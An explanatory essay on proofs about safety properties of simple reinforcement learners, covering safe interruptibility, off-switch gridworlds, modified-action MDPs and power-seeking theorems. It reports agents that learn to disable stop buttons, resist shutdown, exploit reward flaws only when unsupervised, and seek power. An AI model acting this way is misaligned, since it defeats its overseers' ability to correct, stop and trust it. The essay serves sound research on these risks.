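# The research value of proving safety properties for tabular and toy reinforcement learners

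## What a safety theorem about a simple learner says

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect reward. Its designer writes a rule that scores each action by its consequences, and the agent looks for behaviour with a high total score. AI safety researchers study the problems that such behaviour may cause. An agent might resist being shut down, or acquire resources that nobody intended it to have. It might also earn a high score while doing badly at what its designer wanted, which researchers call reward hacking.

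Since the mid-2010s, some of these researchers have tried to answer such questions with proofs. Neural networks with billions of parameters are too complicated for most proofs, so the theorems are about much simpler agents. Some store one number for each action in each situation, and others are idealised agents that already behave perfectly. They act in toy environments, small artificial worlds, often grids of squares, that each isolate one problem.

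### States, actions and values

Nearly all of these theorems use one model, the Markov decision process, or MDP. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines it by five components: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ of moving to state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, a reward for each transition, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. The agent also sees the full state. A poker player, who cannot see the other hands, faces a harder problem called a partially observable MDP.

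A policy, written $\pi$, gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of all future rewards, with later ones counting for less:

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. The discount can represent impatience or, as Jensen (2023) suggests in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*, a fixed chance $1-\gamma$ that the task ends at each step. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on. $Q^*$ denotes the action values under the best possible policy. An agent that knew $Q^*$ would need no further planning, because it could pick the action with the largest value in each state.

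Jensen's running example is a typical toy environment. The agent starts in one corner of a grid and must reach a goal at the far end of the same row without walking off a cliff. The reward is 50 for reaching the goal, −100 for falling off the cliff, and −1 for every other step.

### Two learning rules

A tabular learner stores a separate estimate $Q(s,a)$ for every state and action, and after each step it corrects one entry of the table. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins proposed in 1989, makes the correction this way:

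$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(s',b) - Q(s,a)\right]$$

$s$ is the state the learner was in, $a$ the action it took, $r$ the reward it received and $s'$ the state it reached. The maximum is over every action $b$ available in $s'$. The bracket is the difference between a new estimate (the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action) and the old entry. The step size $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the fraction of that difference added to the old entry.

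Sarsa differs in one term:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\,r + \gamma\, Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

Sarsa (named for the sequence state, action, reward, state, action) uses $a'$, the action the agent actually takes next, whereas Q-learning uses the action the agent currently rates highest. The two rules therefore differ only when the agent explores, meaning that it tries a different action in order to learn.

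The two rules can produce very different updates in the cliff example. Suppose an entry is 20, the step size is 0.5 and there is no discounting. The agent takes an ordinary step, with a reward of −1, to a square beside the edge, where its best action has a value of 40 and stepping off has a value of −100. It then explores by stepping off. Q-learning uses the value of the best action and raises the earlier entry to 29.5, while Sarsa uses the value of the action taken and lowers the entry to −40.5. Over many episodes, Q-learning estimates what the best policy would earn from each square, while Sarsa estimates what this agent earns, including when it falls while exploring. Researchers call Q-learning off-policy and Sarsa on-policy.

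The difference can change which action is best. *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2000) gives an example with three states. If the agent never explores, going right from the middle state has a value of 75.8 and going left has a value of 74.9. If it takes exploratory actions half the time, it too often makes a low-reward move after going right, so going left becomes better, with a value of 58.8 compared with 58.6 for going right.

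### Why the table converges

The entries of a Q-learning table converge to $Q^*$ with probability one under certain conditions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (Rawat, 2026) lists the usual ones, each of which the proof uses: finitely many states and actions, bounded rewards, infinitely many visits to every state-action pair, and step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate.

The core of the argument is an idealised update that a learner could perform if it knew the transition probabilities:

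$$(FQ)(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{b} Q(s',b)$$

If we apply $F$ to two different tables and subtract the results, the rewards cancel, leaving $\gamma$ times an average of differences between the tables. This is at most $\gamma$ times the largest difference. So $F$ brings any two tables closer together, and $Q^*$ is the only table it leaves unchanged. With $\gamma = 0.9$, each application reduces the largest error by at least a tenth.

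A real learner does not know the transition probabilities, so it must treat the one next state it sees as if it were the average. Jaakkola, Jordan and Singh (1993) handled this in *On the Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Dynamic Programming Algorithms* with stochastic approximation, the theory of solving an equation from noisy measurements. The proof relies on the world being Markov and fully observed. The next state then depends only on $s$ and $a$, so the noise in the sample averages to zero whatever happened before. If some hidden fact also influenced the next state, the average could depend on how the agent reached $s$, and this step of the proof would fail.

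The step sizes must satisfy two conditions for every state-action pair:

$$\sum \alpha = \infty \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum \alpha^2 < \infty$$

The infinite first sum lets the learner move far enough to correct any starting value, and the finite second sum makes the noise die away. A step size of $1/n$ on the $n$th visit meets both conditions. With a constant step size, the second sum is infinite and the entries may keep fluctuating forever. With a step size of $1/n^2$, the first sum is finite and the entries may stall before they reach the correct values.

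Regehr and Ayoub (2021) point out in *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely* that requiring the step sizes to sum to infinity already guarantees infinitely many visits, since step sizes no larger than 1 cannot add up to infinity over finitely many visits. Because the world is finite, the proof can bound the largest error across the whole table at once. Using a table also matters because updating one entry leaves the others unchanged.

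Sarsa also needs the agent's exploration to shrink to zero over time. Singh and colleagues write its update as the Q-learning update plus an error term, the gap between the value of the action taken and the value of the best one. This gap disappears only if exploration does, yet every state-action pair must still be visited infinitely often. Exploring with probability $c/n$ on the $n$th visit to a state, for some $c$ between 0 and 1, meets both requirements because the probabilities shrink to zero while their sum diverges.

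For safety, two features of these theorems deserve notice. They describe a limit, and the conduct of the agent on the way there can be dreadful: a learner that tries every action in every state infinitely often walks off the cliff infinitely often. The time needed also grows with the table. Rawat reports that the best variants of Q-learning need a number of samples roughly proportional to

$$\frac{|\mathcal S|\,|\mathcal A|}{(1-\gamma)^3\,\varepsilon^2}$$

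where the numerator counts the state-action pairs and $\varepsilon$ is the error one will tolerate. No method can do substantially better in the worst case.

### Kinds of theorem

Convergence theorems are algorithm results, meaning they describe what a named learning rule converges to under stated conditions. A well-known safety theorem of this type concerns whether an agent that people sometimes interrupt will learn to avoid interruption. The answer depends on the one term that differs between Q-learning and Sarsa.

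Other theorems describe optimal policies, which maximise reward exactly, without considering how they are learned. The classic example is the principle of optimality. In a finite MDP with discounting, some policy that always takes the same action in the same state does at least as well, from every starting state, as any policy that randomises or uses the full history. This result shows what optimal behaviour can look like, but not whether any training process would produce it. The power-seeking theorems, which concern whether reward-maximising policies tend to keep their options open, have the same limitation.

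A problem-setting result is about how rewards and policies relate to one another, for good and bad policies alike, and it mentions no learning rule. Take the discounted number of times that a policy $\pi$ can expect to visit each state-action pair:

$$d^\pi(s,a) = \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\, \Pr(s_t = s,\, a_t = a)$$

Rawat sets out the correspondence between these visit counts and policies. Every policy that does not change over time has its own counts, and one can recover a policy from any feasible set of counts by dividing each count by the total for its state. The expected return is the sum of each count times its reward, so two policies with the same counts have the same expected return under every reward. This correspondence is relevant to when one reward can safely replace another.

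A theorem can also be either a guarantee, which proves that a good property holds in every case that meets its assumptions, or a counterexample, which proves that a hoped-for general claim fails in at least one case. The convergence theorem for Q-learning is a guarantee. Rawat recounts a counterexample about the Decision Transformer, a network that learns from records of past behaviour to produce the actions that usually went with a given return. In a small gambling MDP, asking the network for a high return does not yield a good policy. The highest returns in the records went to lucky gamblers, so the network gambles when a safe action would have a higher average return, even with unlimited data. The three-state world of Singh and colleagues is a counterexample to the claim that the best action never depends on how much the agent explores.

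If one of a guarantee's assumptions fails, the conclusion may still be true, but the theorem no longer gives a reason to believe it. A counterexample shows that a failure can occur, but not how often it does.

### How engineers train a large model

A large language model begins with pretraining, in which a neural network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) lists three open models with vocabularies of 128,000 to 150,000 tokens, one of which was pretrained on about 36 trillion tokens. Engineers usually then fine-tune the network on sample answers so that it replies to a question instead of just continuing the text.

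Reinforcement learning comes after that. The model writes several answers to a prompt, a reward signal ranks them, and an update shifts the network's parameters to make the tokens of the better answers more likely (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The signal may come from a second network trained on human preferences, or from an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is right. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model, describes a stage with roughly 100,000 prompts that used both automatic checks and a language model's judgements as rewards. Engineers often also penalise the model for straying far from its starting point, called the reference policy.

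This stage has been small compared with pretraining, though its share is growing. For DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, Lambert estimates that it took 147,000 hours of processor time, versus 2.8 million for pretraining the base model. *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025) uses a single pass through its reinforcement learning data and a constant step size.

Reinforcement learning on a language model can also be described as an MDP. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) treats the prompt as the state and the whole response as the action, but the state could also be the text so far and the action the next token. Unlike a tabular learner, a neural network uses function approximation. It represents its policy with shared parameters, so an update after one prompt alters its answers to others. This sharing makes the network useful, since a table would contain nothing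 about a prompt that was absent from training, but it also means that a step of the tabular proof no longer holds. Rawat notes that there are no global convergence guarantees outside tabular settings. The essay *An Incomplete Theory for RL* goes further and calls the theory of reinforcement learning "at odds with RL practice", because much of it rests on strong assumptions about what the network can represent.

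The starting point also matters more for a language model than for the tabular learner. In the tabular theorem, the initial entries lose their influence as training continues, but a language model trained with reinforcement learning can only learn from answers it produces. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, says that reinforcement learning "cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes."

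| Assumption in the simple theory | Status for a large language model |
|---|---|
| A separate entry for each state and action | Fails. All prompts share the same parameters. |
| Finitely many states and actions | True on paper. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 10⁵¹ strings of ten tokens. |
| Infinitely many visits to every pair | Fails. *Olmo 3* has roughly 100,000 prompts, and the model tries a tiny fraction of possible answers to each. |
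| Step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate | Fails in *Front-Loading Reasoning*, where the step size is constant. |
| A fully observed Markov state | Holds if the task is text alone. Fails when the model acts on websites, files or people that it sees only in part. |
| Starting values that wash out | Fails. The pretrained model determines which answers get a trial. |
| Updates by Q-learning or Sarsa | Usually fails. Common methods adjust the probabilities of answers directly and keep no table of action values. |
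| Exact maximisation of reward (optimality results) | Fails. Training stops after a limited run. |

Researchers draw opposite conclusions from a list like this. Critics say that a theorem whose assumptions nearly all fail is a result about something else, and that working on it takes effort away from the systems people build. Defenders reply that more than a theorem's conclusion might transfer, that is, survive in systems that violate its assumptions. A toy theorem might make a *concept* precise, because its author has to say exactly what "interruptible" or "reward hacking" means. It might *refute* a general claim that people had been relying on. It might supply a training *method* that engineers can try on a neural network without the proof, or a *prediction* of how trained networks will behave. A theorem can succeed in one of these roles and fail in the others, so a critic who has prediction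 in mind may not disagree with a defender who is thinking of concepts.

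## A theorem about interruptible agents and what became of it

Researchers have had ten years to try one theorem in all of these roles. It concerns an agent that people sometimes override while it is still learning. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) introduces the problem with a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in boxes from outside, which its owners care about more. But it rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it in, so the trip earns nothing. Because of these interruptions, a robot that learns from experience will find that going out earns about half of what it should, and will settle for sorting even though its designers wrote the correct reward.

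The same experience could teach a robot to disable its stop button. Orseau and Armstrong want an agent that learns neither to avoid interruptions nor to seek them. This problem arises only for agents that keep learning while in use. If engineers train a policy without interruptions, freeze it and then add a stop button, the policy can't learn from being stopped.

### What the definition requires

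Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour and leave its observations alone. From the learner's side, it looks as if the agent had chosen the operator's action itself. Their scheme has three parts. The function $I(s)$ gives the probability that state $s$ calls for an interruption, for instance because someone has pressed the button. The interruption policy $\pi^{\text{INT}}$ supplies the actions the agent takes while interrupted, such as standing still. The number $\theta_t$ is the probability that the agent obeys at time $t$. An agent whose own policy is $\pi$ then behaves as follows:

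$$\text{INT}^\theta(\pi)(a \mid s) = \theta_t I(s)\,\pi^{\text{INT}}(a \mid s) + \left[1 - \theta_t I(s)\right]\pi(a \mid s)$$

Write $V^\pi(h)$ for the expected return from following $\pi$, without interruption, after a history $h$. Let $h_t$ be the history that the interrupted agent has produced by time $t$, and $\pi^*$ the best policy for a world without interruptions. The policy $\pi$ is safely interruptible if, for every choice of $I$ and $\pi^{\text{INT}}$, there is a sequence $\theta_t$ rising to 1 for which

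$$V^{\pi^*}(h_t) - V^{\pi}(h_t) \to 0 \quad \text{with probability one.}$$

The agent's learned behaviour therefore approaches the best behaviour for a world in which nobody will interrupt it again, however often people have interrupted it. A weaker version of the definition requires only that the average gap between the two shrink to zero over time.

The sequence $\theta_t$ has to start below 1 because an agent that obeyed every press from the beginning might never try its own actions in some states, and so could not learn what they were worth. It has to approach 1 because an agent that kept ignoring the button would be no use to the operator. Orseau and Armstrong give a schedule that meets both requirements. On the $n$th visit to a state, the agent explores with probability $c/\sqrt{n}$ and ignores an interruption with probability $c'/\sqrt{n}$, where $c$ and $c'$ are constants between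 0 and 1. The chance that it does both is $cc'/n$, and since these chances add up to infinity, the agent tries every action infinitely often. The exploration rate of $c/n$ that suffices for ordinary Sarsa would fall too fast here, because the product would shrink like $1/n^{1.5}$, which has a finite sum.

This schedule may be too slow for an operator standing next to a real machine. With $c' = 1$, the agent ignores one press in ten on its hundredth visit to a state and still ignores one in a hundred on its ten-thousandth.

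### One room, two learners

A small example shows how the theorem distinguishes Q-learning from Sarsa. At the start, the agent can go Left, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, or Right, which gives no reward and leads to a room. In the room, Go gives a reward of 2 and Back gives 0, and both end the episode. An operator forces Back 90% of the time. There is no discounting.

When the operator forces Back, a Q-learner records that it took Back and received 0. Otherwise it takes Go and records 2, so its entries for the room converge to 2 for Go and 0 for Back. Q-learning values Right by the higher of the two entries, so Right is worth 2 and the agent keeps choosing it over Left. The operator changes how often each entry is updated but not the value it converges to.

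Sarsa values Right by the action that actually follows. Once exploration has faded, that comes to

$$0.1 \times 2 + 0.9 \times 0 = 0.2,$$

so Sarsa goes Left and has learned to avoid the room where people interrupt it. If the operator succeeds with probability $\theta$, Sarsa's value for Right is $2(1-\theta)$, which falls below the value of Left as soon as the operator succeeds more than half the time. As $\theta$ rises towards 1, the bias gets worse.

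Orseau and Armstrong repair Sarsa by changing one term in its update. Their "Safe Sarsa" uses a fresh action sampled from the agent's own policy for the next state, regardless of what the operator made the agent do there. In the room, that action is Go more and more often, so the value of Right converges to 2.

Because it is safely interruptible, the Q-learner earns only 0.2 per episode on average, when it could earn 1 by going Left. The definition requires this, since the agent must act as though each interruption were the last. The example also shows why $\theta$ cannot be 1 from the start. If the operator always forced Back, the entry for Go would never change from its initial value. If that value were 0, the Q-learner would value Right at 0 and avoid the room, as Sarsa does.

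The proof for Q-learning is short because it relies mostly on the convergence theorem. The theorem's only requirement for how actions are chosen is that every state-action pair is visited infinitely often, so an operator can choose some of the actions. Once the Q-values have converged, an agent that takes the highest-valued action in each state behaves optimally whenever nobody interrupts it.

Now suppose the software logs blocked commands differently. When the agent sends the command Go and the operator blocks it, the log records that the agent took Go and received 0. The entry for Go becomes an average over both outcomes, 0.2, and Q-learning values Right at 0.2 as well, so it goes Left, like Sarsa. Only the action column of the log has changed, not the room or the operator. Q-learning is designed to learn how the world responds to actions, and the new log makes the interruption part of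 the world's response to Go.

So the guarantee depends on how engineers connect the button. Many real interruptions fit the second description better than the first. If someone cuts the power or lifts the robot off the ground, the last command it issued was still "go forward". The theorem covers an interruption only if engineers route the override through the agent's own choice of action and log the action that took place.

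Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison took a different approach in *Enter the Matrix* (2017). Their agent collects reward by standing on a blue square, and an operator can press a button to move it off. When trained with an ordinary button, the agent learned to walk to the button, disable it and return, for a total reward of 9,945, slightly below the maximum. When trained with a modified button that feeds it a simulated state in which it never left the square, the agent learned to stay where it was. This method hides the interruption from the agent, whereas Orseau and Armstrong let the agent see everything that happens.

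### Several learners at once

The theorem covers a single learner. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe how it can fail with two. Adam's self-driving car is in front of Bob's on a narrow road, and Adam often takes over to brake, which slows both cars. Adam does not dare brake when Bob's car is very close. Although Bob's car is never interrupted itself, it learns that tailgating stops the interruptions to Adam's car, and it accepts a small penalty for following so closely.

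With several agents, there may be no single best policy for learning to approach, because each agent's best behaviour depends on what the others do. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore replaced the part of the definition that refers to optimal behaviour. Their "dynamic" version requires that the agents still explore everything and that the update an agent makes from a given state, action and set of current estimates does not depend on $\theta$.

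Q-learners satisfy this definition if they see every agent's actions, but not if they see only their own. A game with a single state is a counterexample. Two agents each choose 0 or 1 and receive a reward of 1 if their choices match. If interruptions push the second agent towards 1, choosing 0 earns the first agent the reward less often, and the first agent cannot tell that interruptions are the cause. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that these learners do satisfy the definition if every agent is told when an interruption has occurred and discards those steps.

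Orseau and Armstrong warn that discarding data can introduce its own bias. If interruptions happened only when an action led to one place, deleting those steps would make that place look unreachable. Discarding interrupted steps works in this model because an interruption affects which actions the agents take but does not depend on where those actions lead.

The exploration rate falls much more slowly with more agents. For $m$ agents, El Mhamdi and colleagues set it to $c/n^{1/m}$ after $n$ visits to a state, so with ten agents and $c = 1$, each agent still explores about a quarter of the time after a million visits. They designed this schedule for an operator who tries to interrupt every agent at every step, and they expect that practical systems could use a faster one. They left neural networks to future work and warned that a network might overfit to the states that interruptions push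 the agents into.

### The off-switch test

The first test on neural networks came later that year in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), which introduced a set of toy environments for safety problems. In the off-switch environment, the agent must pass through a narrow corridor to reach a goal worth 50 points, and it loses 1 point per step. One square in the corridor interrupts the agent half the time and holds it there until the episode ends, after at most 100 steps. A button off the direct route disables the interruption. An agent that maximises reward will detour to press it, while a safely interruptible agent should walk straight down the corridor and risk being interrupted.

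Leike and colleagues trained two agents, Rainbow and A2C, for a million steps, each with a small network of two hidden layers. Rainbow is a descendant of Q-learning that replaces the table with a network. A2C is an on-policy method that adjusts the probabilities of its actions directly. A2C learned to press the button. Rainbow ignored the interruptions and left the button alone, as one would expect from the 2016 theorem.

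This is evidence that the prediction can hold for an agent that doesn't use a table, though it comes from only one small grid. Leike and colleagues ran 20 random seeds and dropped the worst-performing quarter. They also had to make two adjustments that off-the-shelf Rainbow lacks. When an interruption held the agent in place, they changed the code to record the action that the mechanism had imposed ("up") instead of the one the agent had proposed ("left"). They also turned off a standard feature of Rainbow that adds up rewards over several steps before updating, because it makes the learning partly on-policy.

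A second environment shows a drawback of this indifference. The agent is on its way to a gold coin worth 50 and passes a flask of whisky worth 5. If it drinks, 90% of its later moves become random exploration. Rainbow drinks the whisky because the same property that keeps it from resisting its operator makes it ignore this damage to itself, so it values the rest of the route as if its moves would not be random. When Leike and colleagues gave Rainbow a Sarsa update instead, it learned to walk around the flask.

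### Which learners ignore an override

Leike and colleagues explained these results by the difference between off-policy and on-policy learning. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) showed that this explanation is wrong in general. The paper defines a modified-action MDP as an ordinary MDP plus a function $P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$, which gives the probability that action $a$ takes place in state $s$ when the agent's policy is $\pi$. The operator's button is one example, but $P_A$ can depend on the whole policy, so it could also describe a supervisor who inspects the agent's network before letting it act.

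The equation that defines $Q^*$ does not contain $P_A$, so its solution cannot depend on the override. Langlois and Everitt prove that tabular Q-learning still converges to that solution if every state-action pair occurs infinitely often, which extends the 2016 result to a much wider class of overrides. They add that the usual random exploration no longer guarantees this condition, because the override may block an action every time the agent chooses it.

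Safe Sarsa, also called Virtual Sarsa, converges to the same values even though it is an on-policy method, drawing the action for its update from its current policy. Whether a learning rule ignores overrides depends on the quantity it estimates. It ignores them if it estimates the value of the agent's own intended actions, but takes them into account if it estimates what actually happens. Methods that try out whole policies and keep those with the highest total reward, such as evolution strategies, adapt to overrides most fully.

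Langlois and Everitt tested four learners on simplified versions of the two gridworlds:

| Learner | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Safe (Virtual) Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No |

No learner behaved well in both worlds. The designer can get both right with Q-learning by treating the off switch as a change of action and the whisky as part of how the world works. This is the same choice of log as in the two-path example, and someone has to decide in advance which interventions the agent should learn about. Some Safe Sarsa agents also swung back and forth between strategies. Langlois and Everitt attribute this to the constant step size, which violates one of the theorem's conditions.

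In their third and most troubling experiment, an agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality. In simulation, it gets 0 points for doing the work honestly and 1 for exploiting a flaw in the reward. In reality, it gets 2 and 3. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent loses 3 points. In all 100 runs, Q-learning chose reality, tried to exploit the flaw and got caught. Ordinary Sarsa chose the simulation, where nobody checked its work. The evolution strategy learned to work honestly in the simulation and exploit the flaw in reality. Langlois and Everitt argue that the Q-learner may be preferable, because the supervisor can see from its low score that something is wrong with the reward.

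By this point the original prediction had become more accurate but less reassuring. Orseau and Armstrong had left open whether methods that search directly over policies could be made safe. In these gridworld tests, the agents trained with the two methods of that kind, A2C and the evolution strategy, disabled the switch. Engineers commonly train language models with methods closer to A2C than to Q-learning.

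### Agents that already know about the button

Safe interruptibility concerns what an agent learns from interruptions. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Interruptibility*, classes it as one part of corrigibility, the wider problem of building an agent that lets its creators correct their mistakes, and says of an interrupted agent that "it must not learn to avoid future interruptions." An agent that already understands what a stop button does could work out, without ever being interrupted, that shutdown would reduce its reward, and plan accordingly. A language model could do this because its training text contains many discussions of off switches, and researchers have since measured shutdown resistance in such models directly.

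Orseau and Armstrong anticipated a version of this worry and answered it with the most ambitious theorem in their paper. They consider an idealised planner that no computer could run. It goes through a list of all computable deterministic worlds, finds the first one consistent with everything it has seen, and follows the best policy for that world, with occasional bursts of random exploration. They prove that this planner meets the weaker version of their definition, which refutes the claim that any sufficiently capable reward maximiser must resist being switched off.

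The theorem does less to answer the objection about an agent that plans around shutdown. In the planner's models of the world, its chosen actions always take place, so the override is outside anything it plans about. The planner is safe because its models leave out the fact that worries critics, which is that its actions can be overridden.

In another theorem in the same paper, Orseau and Armstrong prove that a policy that maximises return while taking its own future interruptions into account is not safely interruptible in general. In their example, with a discount factor of 0.5, an uninterrupted agent would earn 2 by entering a certain state. If the operator intervenes there at least half the time, entering is worth at most 1.75, while staying out is worth 1.8, so the agent stays out.

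"Safely Interruptible Agents" also concedes that interruptions announced in advance may need "a completely different solution". If an agent knows that it will be off every night at two o'clock, people want it to finish or suspend its work beforehand, which requires it to take the interruption into account.

### What later researchers kept

Later work adopted the definition of safe interruptibility but did not extend the convergence proofs beyond tabular learners. El Mhamdi and colleagues adapted the definition for several agents, and Langlois and Everitt turned it into a general model of overrides. *Discovering Agents* (2022), a paper on representing agents in causal diagrams, uses that model as an example and points out that ignoring the override mechanism is generally suboptimal for the agent, which confirms from another direction that safe interruptibility means giving up reward. The gridworld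 test checked the prediction on small neural networks but did not prove anything about them.

The notation was still in use in October 2026. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when a simulated drone regains control after a pilot or collision-avoidance system has briefly taken over. It adopts both the 2016 interruption scheme and the modified-action MDP, but sets $\theta$ to 1, so overrides always take effect. The drone's network keeps a running memory of the flight, and an override disturbs that memory, which makes collisions more likely afterwards. The best design, which gives the network a signal when an override has occurred, cut such collisions by 74% compared with a standard network.

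This does not test the theorem, because the takeovers during training begin at random times. A drone cannot make them less likely, so it has no opportunity to learn to avoid them. Conrad and colleagues used the vocabulary of the 2016 paper for a problem that paper did not consider, in which an agent accepts an interruption but can still crash after it.

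## The power-seeking theorems and their author's change of mind

The power-seeking theorems are about whether the best policy for an agent's reward involves avoiding the off switch. They assume the agent already follows that policy, whereas the interruption theorems concern an agent that is still learning.

The suspicion that AI agents would seek power is older than the proofs. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012, that staying in operation and gathering resources help with almost any goal, so agents with very different goals would pursue both. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. Sceptics such as Yann LeCun suspected that people who worried about it were projecting human instincts onto machines.

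Alexander Turner, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, thought mathematics could clarify the dispute. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved that in many MDPs most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS accepted the finished paper in 2021. Turner later regretted how the paper treats reward.

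### A formula for power

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. In an MDP, a goal is a reward function $R$, and the best an agent can do from state $s$ is the optimal value $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$, the expected return of an optimal policy. They average this over a distribution $\mathcal D$ of reward functions, with two corrections:

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb E_{R\sim\mathcal D}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

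They subtract $R(s)$ because the agent is already in $s$ and can't change that reward. The fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. For example, if every state gives a reward of 1, the optimal value is $1/(1-\gamma)$. Subtracting 1 leaves $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, and multiplying by the fraction gives 1. POWER is therefore on the scale of reward per step.

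Suppose $\mathcal D$ draws each state's reward independently and uniformly from between 0 and 1. A switched-off agent stays in one state forever, so its POWER is 1/2, the average of a single draw. An agent that can reach three states and stay in the one with the highest reward has a POWER that approaches 3/4 as $\gamma$ approaches 1, since 3/4 is the average of the highest of three draws.

These numbers depend on $\mathcal D$. If the only reward function under consideration gives reward for being switched off, the off state has the most POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore needed a claim that would hold for many distributions, which is why they used the word "most".

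### Eighteen cases out of twenty-four

In a toy example, an agent can either press Off, which shuts it down permanently, or enter a room and stay in any of three places, A, B or C. Each of these four outcomes gives a different reward per step, from 1 to 4. An agent that maximizes its long-run average reward will choose the outcome with reward 4. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards, and Off gets the 4 in six of them, so the optimal policy avoids shutdown in the other 18.

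We could stop at the count, but the proof needs a method that also works in worlds too big to list. Take any assignment that makes Off the best outcome and swap Off's reward with that of another outcome:

| | Off | A | B | C | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rewards | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | Off |
| Swap Off and A | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | A |
| Swap Off and B | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | B |
| Swap Off and C | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | C |

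Each of the six assignments that favour Off yields three that favour staying on, and no assignment is produced twice, so this accounts for all 18.

Turner and colleagues call the set of all such reassignments the orbit of a reward function. Their theorem requires that the futures available after one choice contain a copy of the futures available after the other, once we relabel the states. Here the room contains three copies of "stay in one state for ever". When the condition holds, at least as many members of every orbit favour the choice with more options as favour the other. The 2021 proof uses a single swap, so it guarantees only that a majority never favours shutdown. A later paper proved the three-to-one ratio.

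"Most reward functions" means most ways of rearranging the same rewards among the states, counting each rearrangement once. This gives a probability only if a designer is equally likely to write any of them. Turner and colleagues say in a footnote that some may be more likely than others, and add that designers usually try to specify a good reward.

An optimal agent ends up somewhere other than A in 18 of the 24 cases, the same count as for Off. But a robot can pause at A and move on, so the theorem does not imply that it should avoid entering A, whereas it can never leave Off. Similarly, in the video game Pac-Man, being caught by a ghost leads to a single final screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of possibilities open. Most reward functions over the game's states make it optimal not to die at once, including ones unrelated to the usual score.

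An action can also lead to more POWER but be less likely to be optimal. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one action leads to a state with access to three final outcomes and another leads to a state with access to only two of them. The first action leads to more POWER, 3/4 against 2/3, but it is optimal only a third of the time because it is a longer route to the two outcomes that both states can reach.

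### Where the proof needs an optimal agent

The count of 18 depends on the agent going to the reward of 4 wherever it is. To do that, the agent has to know the reward for every outcome and how to reach each one, and choose on that basis.

An agent that chooses between Off and the room by tossing a coin switches itself off half the time in all 24 cases. Rearranging the rewards does not change its behavior, so it shows no tendency either way. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues calculate POWER for a policy that acts at random at every step and get the plain average reward, because an agent that cannot choose among its options gains nothing from having more of them.

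The same appendix contains a case closer to real learners. One route leads to two easy-to-find outcomes. The other leads to three, but two of these each require one particular action out of $10^{10^{10}}$. By the theorem, the second route offers more power. But an agent that learns by trial and error will practically never find the two hidden outcomes, so the first route is better for such an agent. Turner and colleagues compare this to a lottery, where some policy has you buying the winning ticket but the existence of that policy hardly gives you the power to win.

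They acknowledged that learned policies are rarely optimal and that most real tasks are only partly observable, and they did not claim to prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power. But they expected the main conclusions to generalise, and they conjectured that far-sighted optimal agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

### The argument with Ngo

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, rejected this expectation in a long online exchange with Turner. He thought it was a mistake to reason about optimal policies at all. His example was the optimal policy for a human, meaning the best possible arrangement of neurons for leaving descendants. A person with that arrangement would probably be born knowing an enormous amount, but this doesn't help us predict or change what real people do.

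Turner answered that engineers often train agents with algorithms that provably approach the optimal policy, so it is worth knowing how that policy behaves. Someone who believes that a design would be dangerous at the optimum but safe in practice should have a good explanation. He also defended studying the optimum as a relaxed problem, an easier version to solve first. To work out how a cow rolls downhill, you might start with a spherical cow and then ask which differences from a real cow matter.

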